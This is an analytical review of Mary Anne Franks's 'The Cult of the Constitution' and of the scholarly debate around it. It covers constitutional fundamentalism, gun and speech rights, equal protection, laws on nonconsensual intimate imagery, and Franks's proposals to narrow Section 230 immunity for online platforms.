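# Mary Anne Franks's "The Cult of the Constitution" and the regulation of technology

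## What the book argues about the Constitution

*The Cult of the Constitution* (Stanford University Press, 2019), by the American law professor Mary Anne Franks, argues that Americans revere the Constitution selectively. Franks says they prize the right to speak and the right to own guns but neglect the guarantee of equality, and so end up protecting people who already have power. Her last full chapter applies this argument to the internet and connects it to the regulation of technology.

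Franks grew up in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, where hers was the only Asian family in a small Southern Baptist congregation. She earned a doctorate in literature at Oxford before turning to law, and was teaching at the University of Miami when the book appeared. According to her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Mary Anne Franks*, she now holds a chair in intellectual property, technology and civil rights law at George Washington University. She is also president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a US nonprofit that works against image-based sexual abuse. She published a second book on speech in 2024, and was still criticising popular myths about the First Amendment in *Fearless Speech*, a September 2026 interview with Fox (2026) for the Real News Network.

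### The three amendments

The First Amendment bars Congress from establishing a religion or prohibiting its free exercise. It also protects freedom of speech and of the press, peaceful assembly, and petitions to the government. Courts now apply it to government at every level, though not to private companies.

The Second Amendment is a single awkward sentence that opens with a well-regulated militia, necessary to the security of a free state, and closes with a right of the people to keep and bear arms, which shall not be infringed. Lawyers have long disagreed about how the two halves relate. On the collective reading, which The New Republic's *The Most Mysterious Right* sets out, the amendment only stops the national government from interfering with organised state militias. On the individual reading, it gives each person a right to a gun. The Supreme Court first adopted the individual reading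 in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), as the Federalist Society's *Bruen's Preliminary Preservation of the Second Amendment* recounts, and in *Bruen* (2022) it extended the right to carrying a handgun outside the home. A year before *Bruen*, Franks told the Boston broadcaster WGBH in *Rethinking the Constitution* (2021) that the right to carry in public was a highly politicised idea that had been popular only for the last few decades.

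Franks judges all the other constitutional rights by the equal protection clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to "deny to any person within its jurisdiction the equal protection of the laws". The states ratified the amendment in 1868, after the Civil War.

### What makes a reader a fundamentalist

The central analogy of *The Cult of the Constitution* comes from Franks's childhood. In the preface, she recalls noticing that her neighbours dwelt on Bible verses about homosexuality and women's inferiority and passed over the Golden Rule. They seemed to her to be reading scripture to fit their worldview, while claiming that scripture had shaped it. She later met people who treated the Constitution in the same way.

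Franks calls this habit constitutional fundamentalism. She defines it most fully in a short essay for the website Rorotoko that shares the book's title. Franks (2019) describes people who pick out the passages that suit them, read those passages to their own advantage, and insist that they are only obeying a higher authority. The claim of obedience is essential, so a lobbyist who openly wants looser gun laws because he likes guns may be reading selectively, but he is not a fundamentalist in her sense. A fundamentalist doesn't have to be lying. Franks grants in the same essay that people find it hard to detect when they are presenting their own interests as fidelity to the Constitution, so "bad faith", her usual phrase for the fault, covers a good deal of self-deception.

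Fundamentalism is a way of choosing which clauses of the Constitution count. It differs from originalism, the view that judges should read the Constitution only as its writers meant it when it became law. A judge could in principle apply originalism evenly, including to clauses whose original meaning the judge finds inconvenient. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is not originalist, but Franks treats it as a leading case of fundamentalism about speech. Franks dislikes originalism as well. She told WGBH that it creates a hierarchy between "the people who know" and "the people who believe", much as a cult does, and that lawyers have used it to defend readings of the First and Second Amendments far broader than the history supports.

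Franks objects to reverence for an imagined Constitution that contains whatever people feel ought to be in it. In *Constitutional and Biblical Fundamentalism Are Equally Dangerous*, a July 2019 NBC News piece for which Noah Berlatsky interviewed her, she exempts "respect for foundational principles that we're trying to aspire to" from this criticism.

A superright is a single right that fundamentalists take from the Constitution and place above all the others. In her chapter summaries, Franks identifies it as the right to bear arms for many conservatives and free speech for many liberals, and adds that the chosen right becomes part of the believer's sense of self. The clearest example comes from Wayne LaPierre, then head of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun-rights lobby, who described gun ownership as the right that the others "lean on the most". The Duke law professor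 Joseph Blocher quotes him in *The Second Amendment of Things (and Grievances)* (Blocher 2019), a symposium essay on Franks's book.

The other term is victim-claiming, which Franks defines as "a reversal technique that puts the powerful" in the place of the vulnerable, and the abuser in the place of the abused. It gathers sympathy for the person who did the harm, and often accompanies victim-blaming, which takes sympathy away from the person harmed. She traces the pattern to the Bible stories of her childhood, such as those of Samson and of Joseph in Potiphar's house, in which servants and women repeatedly ruin strong men.

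Blocher sees a claim of victimhood in the complaint that courts treat gun ownership as a "second-class right". Some advocates even accused lower courts of "massive resistance", the phrase for Southern defiance of school desegregation. Blocher answers that gun owners are nothing like an excluded minority, since most Americans accept an individual right to a gun, leading politicians of both parties endorse it, and even very popular measures such as wider background checks fail to pass. This is good evidence that gun owners have political power, but weaker evidence about how courts treat them, which was the main complaint. A group with plenty of support in Congress can still lose in court. Blocher warned that the complaint could soon change legal doctrine, and in *Bruen* the majority later wrote that carrying a gun for self-defence is not a second-class right.

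### White male supremacy, and the thesis in steps

Franks's thesis depends on the phrase "white male supremacy", which many readers will take as an insult, so she defines it carefully in her introduction. It differs from the more familiar "white supremacy" by naming sex as well as race and by covering much more than violent extremists. Franks includes milder believers in racial or gender superiority, mainstream conservatives among them, and also liberals who favour equality in theory while reinforcing existing hierarchies in practice. Under this ideology, the interests of white men take priority over everyone else's. Its adherents may tolerate new rights for other people, but only while those rights do not interfere with those interests. Because it is "an ideology, not an identity", its adherents need not be white or male.

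The argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. The framers wrote the Constitution for white men. Its language was universal, but the men who drafted it were living off the exploitation of women and slaves. They could not plead that nobody knew better, since Abigail Adams was complaining to her husband in 1774 about revolutionaries who fought for a freedom they were "daily robbing and plundering" from others.
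2. Amendments changed that order without ending it. They came late, and in Franks's words they "at most modified white male supremacy, not dislodged it".
3. People now invoke isolated rights, above all speech and guns, in ways that preserve what is left of the old order. Because these rights sound neutral, the preference inside them is hard to see.
4. Liberals do this with speech as conservatives do it with guns. (Conservatives do it with speech too.)

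*An Anti-fundamentalist Believer in the Church of the American Constitution* (JB, 2019), a review by the Yale law professor Jack Balkin, contains the page-by-page quotations behind the first two steps. Balkin recognises the pattern as what the legal scholar Reva Siegel calls "preservation through transformation", in which a status hierarchy gives up some of its old rules and re-emerges with new justifications.

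Few historians would dispute that the framers left women and slaves out. How much the amendments changed this is a matter of degree, and Franks takes a strong position, writing that the core of constitutional power has "never shifted dramatically" away from white men. The main dispute is over whether her argument extends to present-day speech and gun rights. Her definition of white male supremacy lets her say that a policy serves the ideology without saying that its defenders hate anyone, but it also makes the charge difficult to refute. If the ideology is usually concealed in neutral-sounding beliefs, a neutral-sounding defence of free speech cannot show that it is absent. Readers can check who benefits and who is harmed when a right expands, and the book's case rests on examples of that kind.

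### Skokie and Charlottesville

Franks opens with two neo-Nazi demonstrations forty years apart. In 1977 the National Socialist Party of America planned to march through Skokie, Illinois, a Chicago suburb that was home to nearly a thousand Holocaust survivors, in storm-trooper uniforms and with signs reading "Free Speech for the White Man". The village went to court to stop them. The ACLU defended the party, arguing that the First Amendment protected the march however hateful its message. Many people were appalled. Since then, as Franks notes, the case has become the standard example of principled courage about speech, and it helped define free speech absolutism, the view that even the most extreme and repugnant expression must be protected from regulation.

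The party never marched in Skokie. It had originally wanted to use Marquette Park in Chicago, had permission to do so by the time the Skokie case ended, and marched there without serious trouble.

In August 2017 a white supremacist named Jason Kessler organised the "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, ostensibly to protest the removal of a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. City officials tried to move the rally from downtown to a larger site, citing public safety. Kessler sued, represented by the ACLU of Virginia, which argued that the move would violate the First Amendment, and a federal judge blocked it. Demonstrators arrived with swastikas and Confederate flags, and some carried assault rifles, as Virginia law allowed. Fighting broke out almost at once. One man fired a gun into a crowd, and that afternoon a far-right demonstrator drove his car into unarmed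 counter-protesters, injuring thirty-five people and killing Heather Heyer, who was 32.

The ACLU's response was mixed. Three California affiliates said that white supremacists who march "armed to the teeth" and intend harm are not engaging in protected activity. The national office endorsed the whole statement, then added that hateful speech keeps its protection "when expressed non-violently". Its executive director, Anthony Romero, said the organisation did not have to represent groups that insisted on carrying loaded guns.

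Franks focuses on the words "when expressed non-violently". Anyone who says that the Constitution protects speech but not violence assumes that the two can always be told apart, and she thinks Charlottesville showed that they can't. A man holding a rifle beside a swastika flag is expressing a view and also frightening people, some of whom will go home or keep quiet. She argues that when absolutism about speech is combined with absolutism about guns, the two become hard to separate. She adds the internet as a third factor. The Skokie group had printed flyers, while the Charlottesville marchers found one another on extremist websites and talked online before the rally about driving vehicles through opposing crowds.

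The comparison supports less than its place at the front of the book suggests. The killer used a car. The torchlit march the night before, when men attacked students at the University of Virginia, took place on ground the lawsuit did not concern. Virginia's governor, Terry McAuliffe, blamed the court ruling for putting the rally downtown, but nobody can know what the same crowd would have done in the larger park. Leslie Kendrick, a free speech scholar at the university who lives in the city, takes a middle position in *A Tale of Two Cities* (Kendrick, 2019). She argues that speech law had been fairly stable for half a century, so it cannot alone explain why hundreds of people marched under Nazi symbols in 2017, but that it did help them do it. The most direct remedy for armed intimidation at rallies is to ban guns there, which would not restrict what anyone says. Romero's change of practice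 went in that direction. Franks is right that weapons blur the line between speech and violence, but it is harder to justify limiting what unarmed people may say on that basis. For that, she needs the cases of online abuse later in the book.

### Guns and the death of Philando Castile

Franks's chapter on guns argues that the expansive reading of the Second Amendment protects the powerful and endangers everyone else. She says its champions defend neighbourhood vigilantes and police officers, but seldom the victims of domestic violence or police brutality. She also argues that these self-described defenders of the Constitution will sacrifice other rights, including First Amendment rights, for the sake of the Second. In *Constitutional Reckoning* (2019), her reply to Balkinization's symposium on the book, she cites a Florida law that restricted what doctors could say to patients about guns,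 which was the subject of the case nicknamed "Docs v. Glocks".

Reviewers remember the book's example of Philando Castile, a black man whom Minnesota police officer Jeronimo Yanez shot dead during a traffic stop in July 2016. Castile had a permit for his gun and had just told Yanez about it. Summarising the passage in Commonweal, Chris Hammer writes that Castile followed the very laws the NRA champions, and that Franks observes that the NRA said nothing in response.

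That is not quite accurate. Blavity's *NRA, What's Good* reproduces a message the NRA posted on 8 July 2016, which called the reports from Minnesota "troubling" and asked for a thorough investigation but did not name Castile. Colion Noir, a black commentator on the NRA's web channel, also spoke about the case that month, saying in New Hampshire Public Radio's *NRA Criticized For Not Saying More About Philando Castile's Death* (2016) that it "could have easily been me". The later record supports Franks much better. The NRA had promised to say more, but The Impact News' *Remember Philando Castile* (2018) found no statement from it when prosecutors charged Yanez in November 2016 or when a jury acquitted him the following June. Dana Loesch, an NRA spokeswoman, addressed the case on CNN only later, after organisers of the Women's March had pressed the NRA in a letter. Some of the criticism came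 from the right. In *The NRA Shuns a Second Amendment Martyr* (2017), on the conservative site Townhall, a columnist wrote that Castile would still be alive had he been less forthcoming about his gun.

Whether race explains the NRA's silence is a separate question. In MPR News' *NRA still silent on Castile shooting, verdict* (2017), a Slate writer says the NRA would have rallied behind a white Castile from the start, but concedes that its ties to the police partly explain its reluctance. Nicholas Johnson, a black gun owner who has written a book on the subject, attributes the silence to political calculation, saying the NRA saw little to gain from helping a group that already disliked it. Franks does not have to choose between these explanations, because each describes a kind of selective loyalty, which is what she alleges. One case is weak evidence for the stronger claim that the gun right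 in practice belongs to white men. A better test would compare Castile with a white permit holder whom the police had shot in similar circumstances and the NRA had then defended.

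## Equal protection as the test of other rights, and how reviewers received it

Franks would test every constitutional right by asking whether everyone holds it on the same terms, a question she takes from the equal protection clause. Comparing Castile with a white permit holder applies that test to a single case.

### The Golden Rule as constitutional law

Franks came to the Equal Protection Clause through moral philosophy. She recalls in *Preface for The Cult of the Constitution* that she read Immanuel Kant in college and noticed how closely his categorical imperative resembled the Golden Rule. Kant's principle tells people to act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Franks thought it did more than the Golden Rule, because it also tests whether a rule makes sense. A man who says that others must keep their promises to him but he may break his to them has only stated a preference.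 She calls the idea shared by the two principles reciprocity, meaning that a person may claim only the rights he would grant to everyone. When she later studied law, she found the same idea in the Fourteenth Amendment. On her reading, the amendment rules out being selective about which rights count or whose rights count.

Near the end of the book, Franks turns this into a two-part test, in a passage that Balkin quotes at length. The Constitution is violated when the law protects white men's speech or self-defence more than other people's, or when white men's rights infringe the same rights of women or nonwhite men. The first part would catch a self-defence law that in practice acquits white shooters and convicts black ones. The second would apply when a man's threats drive a woman off a website and so stop her from speaking there. A law that gives everyone the same freedom to threaten can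 pass the first part and fail the second.

Franks calls the command of equal protection "inherently anti-fundamentalist" because she thinks nobody can turn it into a superright. A right to speak or to carry a gun can stand alone, since it describes something one person may do. Equal protection has no content until someone compares how two people fare under some other law, so anyone who relies on it has to consider other rights and other people. Franks (2021) repeated the claim in *Book Talk*, an essay based on a Constitution Day lecture.

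American courts do not use the clause this way. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court has required proof that officials meant to discriminate, not just an unequal result. The clause also binds only government, so neither the NRA nor a website can violate it. Franks is arguing about what the clause ought to mean, and much of her remedy doesn't need a judge. Kendrick quotes the book's closing call for an "honest constitutional accounting". Under it, the public would stop listening to people who praise gun rights but ignore it when black men die exercising them, and would press defenders of free speech to respond to the silencing of women. Kendrick wanted more detail on which legal reforms Franks, who has drafted legislation herself, would put first, and how far worries about government abuse should limit them.

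### Balkin's doubts about the Fourteenth Amendment

Kendrick was writing for an October 2019 symposium on the law blog Balkinization. Its organisers, Pasquale and Citron (2019), praised the book warmly in *Balkinization Symposium on Mary Anne Franks, The Cult of the Constitution*, but two of the ten contributors directly attacked the book's remedy.

One reviewer, Balkin, begins by asking why white male supremacy would make the rest of the Constitution suspect but not the Fourteenth Amendment. White men adopted the amendment, and most of them did not expect it to affect coverture, the rules that stripped married women of most of their legal rights. It gave black Americans civil equality without political or social equality. Since then, people have repeatedly invoked it for employers against workers, for men against women, and for white people against black people. The thinkers Franks cites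 for reciprocity raise the same problem, and Balkin quotes Kant dismissing what a black carpenter said because the man was black.

The Fourteenth Amendment's uses are a bigger problem for Franks than its origins. She could say that a good principle may come from bad people, although her own first chapter relies heavily on who wrote the Constitution and why. But her word "inherently" implies that people cannot use the equal protection clause to support hierarchy, and they have. If she calls those uses misreadings, a defender of the ACLU can say the same about bad uses of the First Amendment, and Balkin points out that Franks gives such defenders no credit for it. He advises her to drop the word and accept that any legal principle can serve hierarchy. She could still make the weaker claim that someone who invokes equal protection to favour one group has at least appealed to a standard that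 others can hold him to.

Balkin also distinguishes reciprocity from equality. In Confucian thought, parents and children owe each other duties without being equals. Even the Golden Rule can leave hierarchy in place. A slaveholder could ask how he would want a master to treat him if he were a slave, and conclude that he should be a kind master. The rule in its traditional form doesn't require him to ask whether anyone should be a slave at all, which he would have to do to reach abolition.

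Balkin thinks Franks's real commitment is to the antisubordination principle, the idea that law and society should not let some groups keep others down. That seems right, since in the book she judges rules by their effects on women and minorities, however neutral the wording. Relying on that principle also weakens her case against people who disagree. Almost everyone accepts the Golden Rule, so a reader who rejects it looks selfish or confused, but many people reject antisubordination as a reading of the Constitution, and they are not obviously acting in bad faith.

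### Which kind of equality?

The other critic, Sanford Levinson, a law professor at the University of Texas, calls her reliance on the Golden Rule and Kant "facile" in *It's So Difficult to Break Free of a Cult* (2019). He cites a book by Douglas Rae and others that finds 108 logically defensible theories of equality, and he says the constitutional text gives no clue which one should win. Judges have argued since the nineteenth century over whether the equal protection clause requires government to ignore race altogether or allows racial classifications that help a subordinated group. When Levinson wrote, he counted the Supreme Court as split five to four. In 2023 the Court largely adopted the colour-blind reading when it relied on the clause to end race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

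The same problem arises in free speech law. Kendrick points out that Justice Thurgood Marshall derived the government's duty of neutrality toward ideas from equal protection. He did so in *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* (1972), which Stone (2008) cites for this view of censorship. Chicago had banned picketing near schools but exempted labour disputes, and a man who had been protesting against racial discrimination at a high school won his challenge to the ban. The same equal treatment of speakers protects the neo-Nazis of Skokie. Gun owners also appeal to equality. Blocher observes that the "second-class right" complaint implies that all rights should rank equally, though he adds that many of the people who make it want the gun right ranked first. Franks would reject these last two uses of equality, but to do so she needs an argument about which kind of equality matters, and she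 can't get it from the Equal Protection Clause alone.

### Levinson's case for deeper change

Levinson's larger complaint is that Franks, like most law professors, studies rights and neglects the structure of government. The Senate gives every state two seats whatever its population, which favours white and rural voters. Under Article V, which governs amendments, one legislative chamber in each of thirteen states can block any change, even if those states together hold less than 5 per cent of the population. The Equal Rights Amendment won two-thirds of both houses of Congress and a majority of the states, and still failed. Franks writes that the Constitution's "greatest virtue" is that it can be changed. Levinson answers that it may be the most difficult constitution in the world to change, and that Franks's faith in it makes her a member of the cult she describes.

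Franks had anticipated part of this. In the book she discusses William Lloyd Garrison, the abolitionist who burned the Constitution, and grants that if the document stands for white male supremacy, people should burn it to ash. But she thinks Americans will go on arguing in constitutional terms whatever the Constitution's critics say, so abandoning those terms would leave them to her opponents. The political scientist Simon Gilhooley finds this hesitant in his favourable *Book Review* for U.S. Studies Online. He argues that the Fourteenth Amendment may itself be one of the reforms that re-established white patriarchy in a new form. That would be a strong reason to reject the Constitution, and Franks stops short of saying so.

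Others have since written about constitution-worship with more focus on the Constitution's structural faults. According to Kirkus Reviews, the law professor Aziz Rana's 2024 book *The Constitutional Bind* deals with a Senate that overrepresents thinly populated states and presidents who take office despite losing the popular vote.

### Horn on self-government

The philosopher Walter Horn defends Franks against Levinson on the maxims. He argues that no democratic system can get started without the assumption that people are equal, and that nobody can derive this assumption from anything deeper, so she is entitled to begin with it. But he objects that she relies on it alone. In his view, self-government needs further axioms, because the people must be able to get what they want within the limits of equal treatment, and they cannot if the state narrowly restricts political speech.

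Reciprocity requires a government to distribute rights equally but doesn't set how many it must grant, so a state that silenced everyone equally would satisfy it. Franks plainly doesn't want such a state, so she must value free expression on some other ground.

Horn's own defence of speech is limited. He rejects the "marketplace of ideas", the theory that truth wins out when all ideas circulate freely, and he does not extend protection to stalking, racist epithets or pictures posted without the subject's consent. He and Franks therefore agree about nonconsensual intimate imagery but disagree about political speech, where Horn accepts that a fully democratic majority may still choose to be cruel.

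Levinson also says Franks ignores a standard argument for free speech, that the state can't be trusted as a censor. This argument should trouble her more than most people, because she believes white men hold the state's power. Levinson once volunteered for the ACLU to defend a Ku Klux Klan march in Austin, and says he would take the case again.

### Hammer, and a rewritten First Amendment

In Commonweal, Hammer questions the pairing of the NRA with the ACLU. The NRA used to concentrate on safety and training, and it supported the Gun Control Act of 1968, so its absolutism is fairly recent. The ACLU defends privacy as well as speech. It wants to protect people's location data and stop shops from asking for Social Security numbers, yet it has opposed comprehensive laws against "revenge porn". Hammer thinks these nuances weaken the case for singling out the ACLU. The two groups' histories do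 differ, but the privacy example seems to support Franks's argument. Unless the ACLU can give a good reason for treating location data as private and a stranger's nude photograph as free speech, it is being selective in the way Franks describes.

Hammer also complained that Franks praises the amendment process without proposing an amendment. Franks later proposed new versions of both the First and Second Amendments in a December 2021 Boston Globe piece. The Washington Examiner's *In Boston Globe op-ed, law professor asks for ‘redo’ of First Amendment* (2021) reproduces her version of the First. It gives every person freedom of expression, consistent with the same right in others and "subject to responsibility for abuses". It resolves conflicts between such rights according to "the principle of equality and dignity of all persons".

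The Examiner's columnist called the definition circular and the language about abuses an invitation to tyrants. Neither charge is very strong. The idea that everyone else's equal right limits one's own is old, and some state constitutions, including New York's, have long made speakers responsible for abusing the right to speak. The columnist's question about who decides is a better objection to the sentence on equality and dignity, since a judge would have to weigh one person's speech against another's dignity with little guidance. The Week's *Progressives are ready to edit the Constitution. Are conservatives ready to answer?* likewise judged the rewrites no improvement. The rewrites also fit poorly with the book, because if the Fourteenth Amendment already makes equality the rule for conflicts between rights, the First Amendment shouldn't need a sentence saying so.

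### Franks's reply to the symposium

Franks had answered Balkin and Levinson two years earlier, in *Constitutional Reckoning* (December 2019). It opens with Barbara Jordan, the black congresswoman from Texas who said in 1974, while arguing for the president's impeachment, that her faith in the Constitution was "whole." Jordan knew that the framers had left her out, and she used their document against a white president.

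Franks reads Balkin as recommending constitutional redemption and Levinson as recommending constitutional revolution, and she declines both in favour of a "reckoning". Her main target is bad faith, so she wants to judge people as well as texts, crediting those who struggled to make "we the people" true and condemning those who use the phrase to put themselves first. She denies fetishising the equal protection clause and says she wants to "leverage it against selective uses of other parts of the Constitution".

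This is a reasonable practical answer to Levinson. As she says, anyone working outside a law faculty has to contend with the Constitution that exists, though that doesn't make Article V easier to use. She also answers part of Balkin's point about history. If the credit belongs to the people who forced the changes, as Marshall argued in a bicentennial essay that she quotes, then the clause can be defended even if the people who wrote it weren't innocent. "Leverage" is also a more modest word than "inherently", since other people can use the same leverage. But *Book Talk* shows that she didn't give up the stronger claim.

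Franks does not take up Balkin's distinction between reciprocity and equality, or say which theory of equality she holds. Her focus on bad faith can't settle that question, because a judge who sincerely believes in colour-blindness may grant everyone the rights he claims for himself and still decide cases in ways that Franks thinks wrong. She answers Kendrick only in part. Kendrick had asked about a thought experiment by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in which a public fund would compensate people whom speech harms. Franks agrees with Schauer's premise, that talk of the price "we" pay for free speech hides who actually bears the harm, but doesn't say whether she would want the fund. She calls the danger that restrictions will also hit vulnerable speakers "a significant concern", then turns to the powerful people who pretend to be vulnerable. Horn wrote later, and her reply does not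 address his point about self-government.

### Prizes and conservative critics

The book won two 2020 PROSE Awards from the Association of American Publishers, one in legal studies and one for the social sciences, and shared a 2020 Independent Publisher Book Award (IPPY) gold medal. Stanford University Press lists these awards on its page for the book, along with praise from the Harvard Law Review and from Mark Rush in the Law and Politics Book Review, who credited Franks with opening "a new and vital debate". Publishers choose which praise to quote, so Balkin's is more informative because it comes with many objections. He called the book one of the best works for some time in the critical legal tradition, whose scholars study how neutral-sounding rights come to favour the powerful. Kirkus Reviews (2019) thought it a worthy addition to the same literature, but "repetitive and a touch too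 sweeping at times".

The conservative responses were hostile. In February 2019, before the book was out, a writer at the Law and Religion Forum objected to it based on the publisher's description. The writer placed it in a growing body of scholarship against free speech rights, under the label "First Amendment Constriction", and complained that the term "fundamentalism" disparages religion by using it to suggest unreasoning commitment. Franks defines fundamentalism by selectivity, not unreason, but the word "cult" in her title invites that reading.

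The reviewer for Chronicles, a conservative magazine, says that Franks would ration white men's rights until everyone was equal and never explains how anyone would administer this. The first charge is unfair, since her test demands the same rights for all, and the second repeats Kendrick's question more rudely. The reviewer also argues that white men do not commit a disproportionate share of gun violence, and that in many cities black men kill 90 per cent of black male murder victims. This is evidence against Franks's phrase about white men's "monopoly on deadly force", but not against her argument about whom the gun lobby defends after a shooting. The review's more telling point is that Franks faults Justice Antonin Scalia for finding a right to self-defence in the Second Amendment, which does not mention one, yet she finds a right to "bodily autonomy" in the Fourteenth, which does not mention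 that either.

Her second book, *Fearless Speech* (2024), drew the same kind of criticism, now mainly about speech. The Free Speech Center's *Mary Anne Franks wrongly criticizes First Amendment as irrelevant to courageous speech* says she treats the free speech clause largely as "a constitutional ball and chain".

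## Free speech absolutism, online abuse and Section 230

Franks wants more people to be able to speak, and she thinks free speech absolutism stands in their way. Absolutists worry that laws have a chilling effect, because people who fear a lawsuit or prosecution keep quiet about things they have every right to say. A woman who closes her account after weeks of rape threats has also been silenced, but absolutists tend not to count this as a chilling effect because no official made her do it.

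The harm from their position therefore falls on the people whom abusers target, a point Franks took from Schauer in her Balkinization reply. Those people may give up a job or a run for office, while a commentator who defends a stranger's right to post abuse loses nothing.

Some people who have depended on the First Amendment for a living concede part of this. In *The View from the Cult*, Kosseff (2019) counts himself among the "free speech cultists". He is a former reporter who has written a history of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. He accepts that a very broad speech right too often amplifies people who silence women and racial minorities.

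It is less clear that more law would mean more speech overall. Franks cites work by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, who found signs that women would take part more online if they knew the law punished harassment. His findings are useful evidence for laws against harassers, but much weaker evidence for laws that make websites liable for what harassers post, which Franks also wants.

### The ACLU and revenge porn

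In her chapter on speech, Franks argues that the left and right have together turned the First Amendment from a protection for the vulnerable into a weapon for the powerful. She finds that the two sides agree about corporate expression, campus speech and revenge porn.

"Revenge porn" is a poor name for nonconsensual intimate imagery because, as Hammer points out in Commonweal, the person who posts the pictures may want money and may have got them from a hidden camera or a hacked account. Motive matters because the ACLU wanted these laws to reach only people who meant to harm the person shown. In 2014 it sued Arizona on behalf of booksellers and others who feared prosecution over newsworthy nudity, such as war photographs, and the state later added a requirement of intent to harm. Under such a rule, a man who sells a stranger's hacked photographs purely for profit may commit no offence.

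The ACLU does not ask for such proof of malice when it defends the privacy of location data. The difference is partly that the revenge porn laws were criminal laws, for which legislators usually require some guilty state of mind. But Franks has the stronger argument, because knowing that the person shown did not consent is already a guilty state of mind.

### What the courts did with the laws

Courts have upheld state laws against nonconsensual pornography, which is evidence against the claim that free speech doctrine protects it. Intermediate courts in Minnesota and Texas struck down their states' laws, but higher courts reversed them. The supreme courts of Vermont (2018), Minnesota (2020) and Indiana (2022) upheld their states' laws under strict scrutiny, the hardest test that a restriction on speech can face. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's law in 2019 under an easier test,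 reasoning that the law protected privacy. Vermont's law required intent to harm, but the basic offences in the other three states did not.

These rulings support Franks's position over the ACLU's on how legislators may write such laws. They also weaken the broad claim that First Amendment doctrine blocks regulation, since judges applied its strictest test and upheld the laws. By 2025 every state had a law of this kind. In an August 2026 Techdirt post, Mike Masnick treated the Minnesota ruling as a "clear roadmap" for legislators and complained that they had ignored it when writing a later law on "nudify" apps.

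The Illinois case also shows why the ACLU worried. On a device she shared with her fiancé, Bethany Austin found messages to him from another woman, including nude pictures. After the engagement ended, he told relatives that she was crazy, and she sent some of them a letter giving her side, with the pictures attached. Prosecutors charged her under a law that Franks's side had fought for. Austin had exposed the other woman without her consent, and the court was entitled to care about that, but the first case to bring the law before the Illinois Supreme Court was still against a woman responding to what a man had said about her.

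First Amendment doctrine has also been an obstacle in stalking cases. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages, because prosecutors had not been required to prove that he was at least reckless about whether the messages would be taken as threats. Franks wrote on Twitter that the Court had "just decreed that stalking is free speech". That overstates the ruling, though it does add to what prosecutors must prove.

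Much of Franks's complaint concerns the First Amendment's influence in places where it doesn't apply. Pasquale and Citron (2019), in *Making a Virtue Out of Neglect*, call this influence "law's halo". People are more likely to admire a course of action if they think the law commands or commends it. Some idealists at technology firms leave harmful posts up because they mistakenly believe the First Amendment binds private companies, while cynics at the same firms notice that doing nothing is cheaper than hiring moderators. State court rulings on criminal statutes do little to change either group's behavior.

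### How Section 230 works

Section 230 was a response to two early lawsuits. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not screen its forums, was not liable for a defamatory post it knew nothing about. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which did screen, had acted as a publisher and could be liable. A service could therefore increase its legal risk by screening what users posted. Two congressmen, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that risk.

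Section 230(c)(1) provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that somebody else provides. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Neither part protects against federal criminal charges or copyright claims, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

The dispute is over the word "publisher". Under older defamation law, a newspaper that printed a libel was liable much as if it had written it. A bookshop or library that passed the libel on was liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was passing on, a rule lawyers call distributor liability. Congress used the word "publisher" in Section 230 and did not mention distributors.

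The question reached the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts joking about the attack and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Furious strangers called him every few minutes, some threatening to kill him. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing, and he sued the company for reacting too slowly. The court ruled against him. It treated distributor liability as a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 barred it too. The judges reasoned that otherwise a service would have to make a legal decision every time anyone complained, and would find it easier to delete the post.

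Most courts have followed *Zeran*. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, Franks (2024) told a House subcommittee that these courts were wrong, because Congress chose one legal term and left out another with a well-established meaning. Justice Clarence Thomas had suggested much the same reading in 2020. Her textual argument is respectable, although Congress has had almost thirty years to correct *Zeran* and hasn't.

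Franks's policy argument is about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the losses. Section 230 protects services whether they remove abuse or ignore it, and ignoring it costs less. She quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in 2003 that companies "may be expected to take the do-nothing option". Her worst example connects the two halves of the book. A restraining order barred Radcliffe Haughton from buying a gun, but in 2012 he found a private seller through the website Armslist and killed his wife and two of her co-workers. In 2019 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected the site.

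Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that the incentive is so simple. In *Mary Anne Franks as Constitutional Truth-Teller*, Chander (2019) observes that hateful material also drives users away, so a company seeking a broad audience has reasons to remove it. That may be true of a large social network with advertisers worried about such material, but Section 230 also covers sites whose whole business is humiliating people, and the same reasoning does not apply to them.

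Chander quotes the book as saying it is "not necessary or beneficial" to give Facebook and similar companies immunity from distributor liability, but notes that Franks approves, as he does, of protecting them when they take material down. Without that protection, a site that bans neo-Nazis would have to worry about being sued by them. In her view, the First Amendment already gives private companies the right to choose what they host, and Section 230(c)(2) mostly spares them from having to prove it at length.

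### Franks's proposed wording

In 2020 Franks and Danielle Citron, a law professor and then CCRI's vice-president, proposed replacing "information" in Section 230(c)(1) with "speech". They saw no reason for a law about publishing to cover everything people do online, such as paying bills and buying dog leashes. They also discussed denying protection to "Bad Samaritans", such as sites that deliberately leave up plainly unlawful material, and making immunity depend on reasonable moderation.

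Franks (2021), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, gave another House hearing a complete redraft that went further. The first part would cover only "speech protected by the First Amendment" that is "wholly provided by another information content provider". A service would lose that protection if it "intentionally encourages, solicits, or generates revenue from this speech". A new clause would deny all of Section 230's protections to anyone who "manifests deliberate indifference to unlawful material or conduct".

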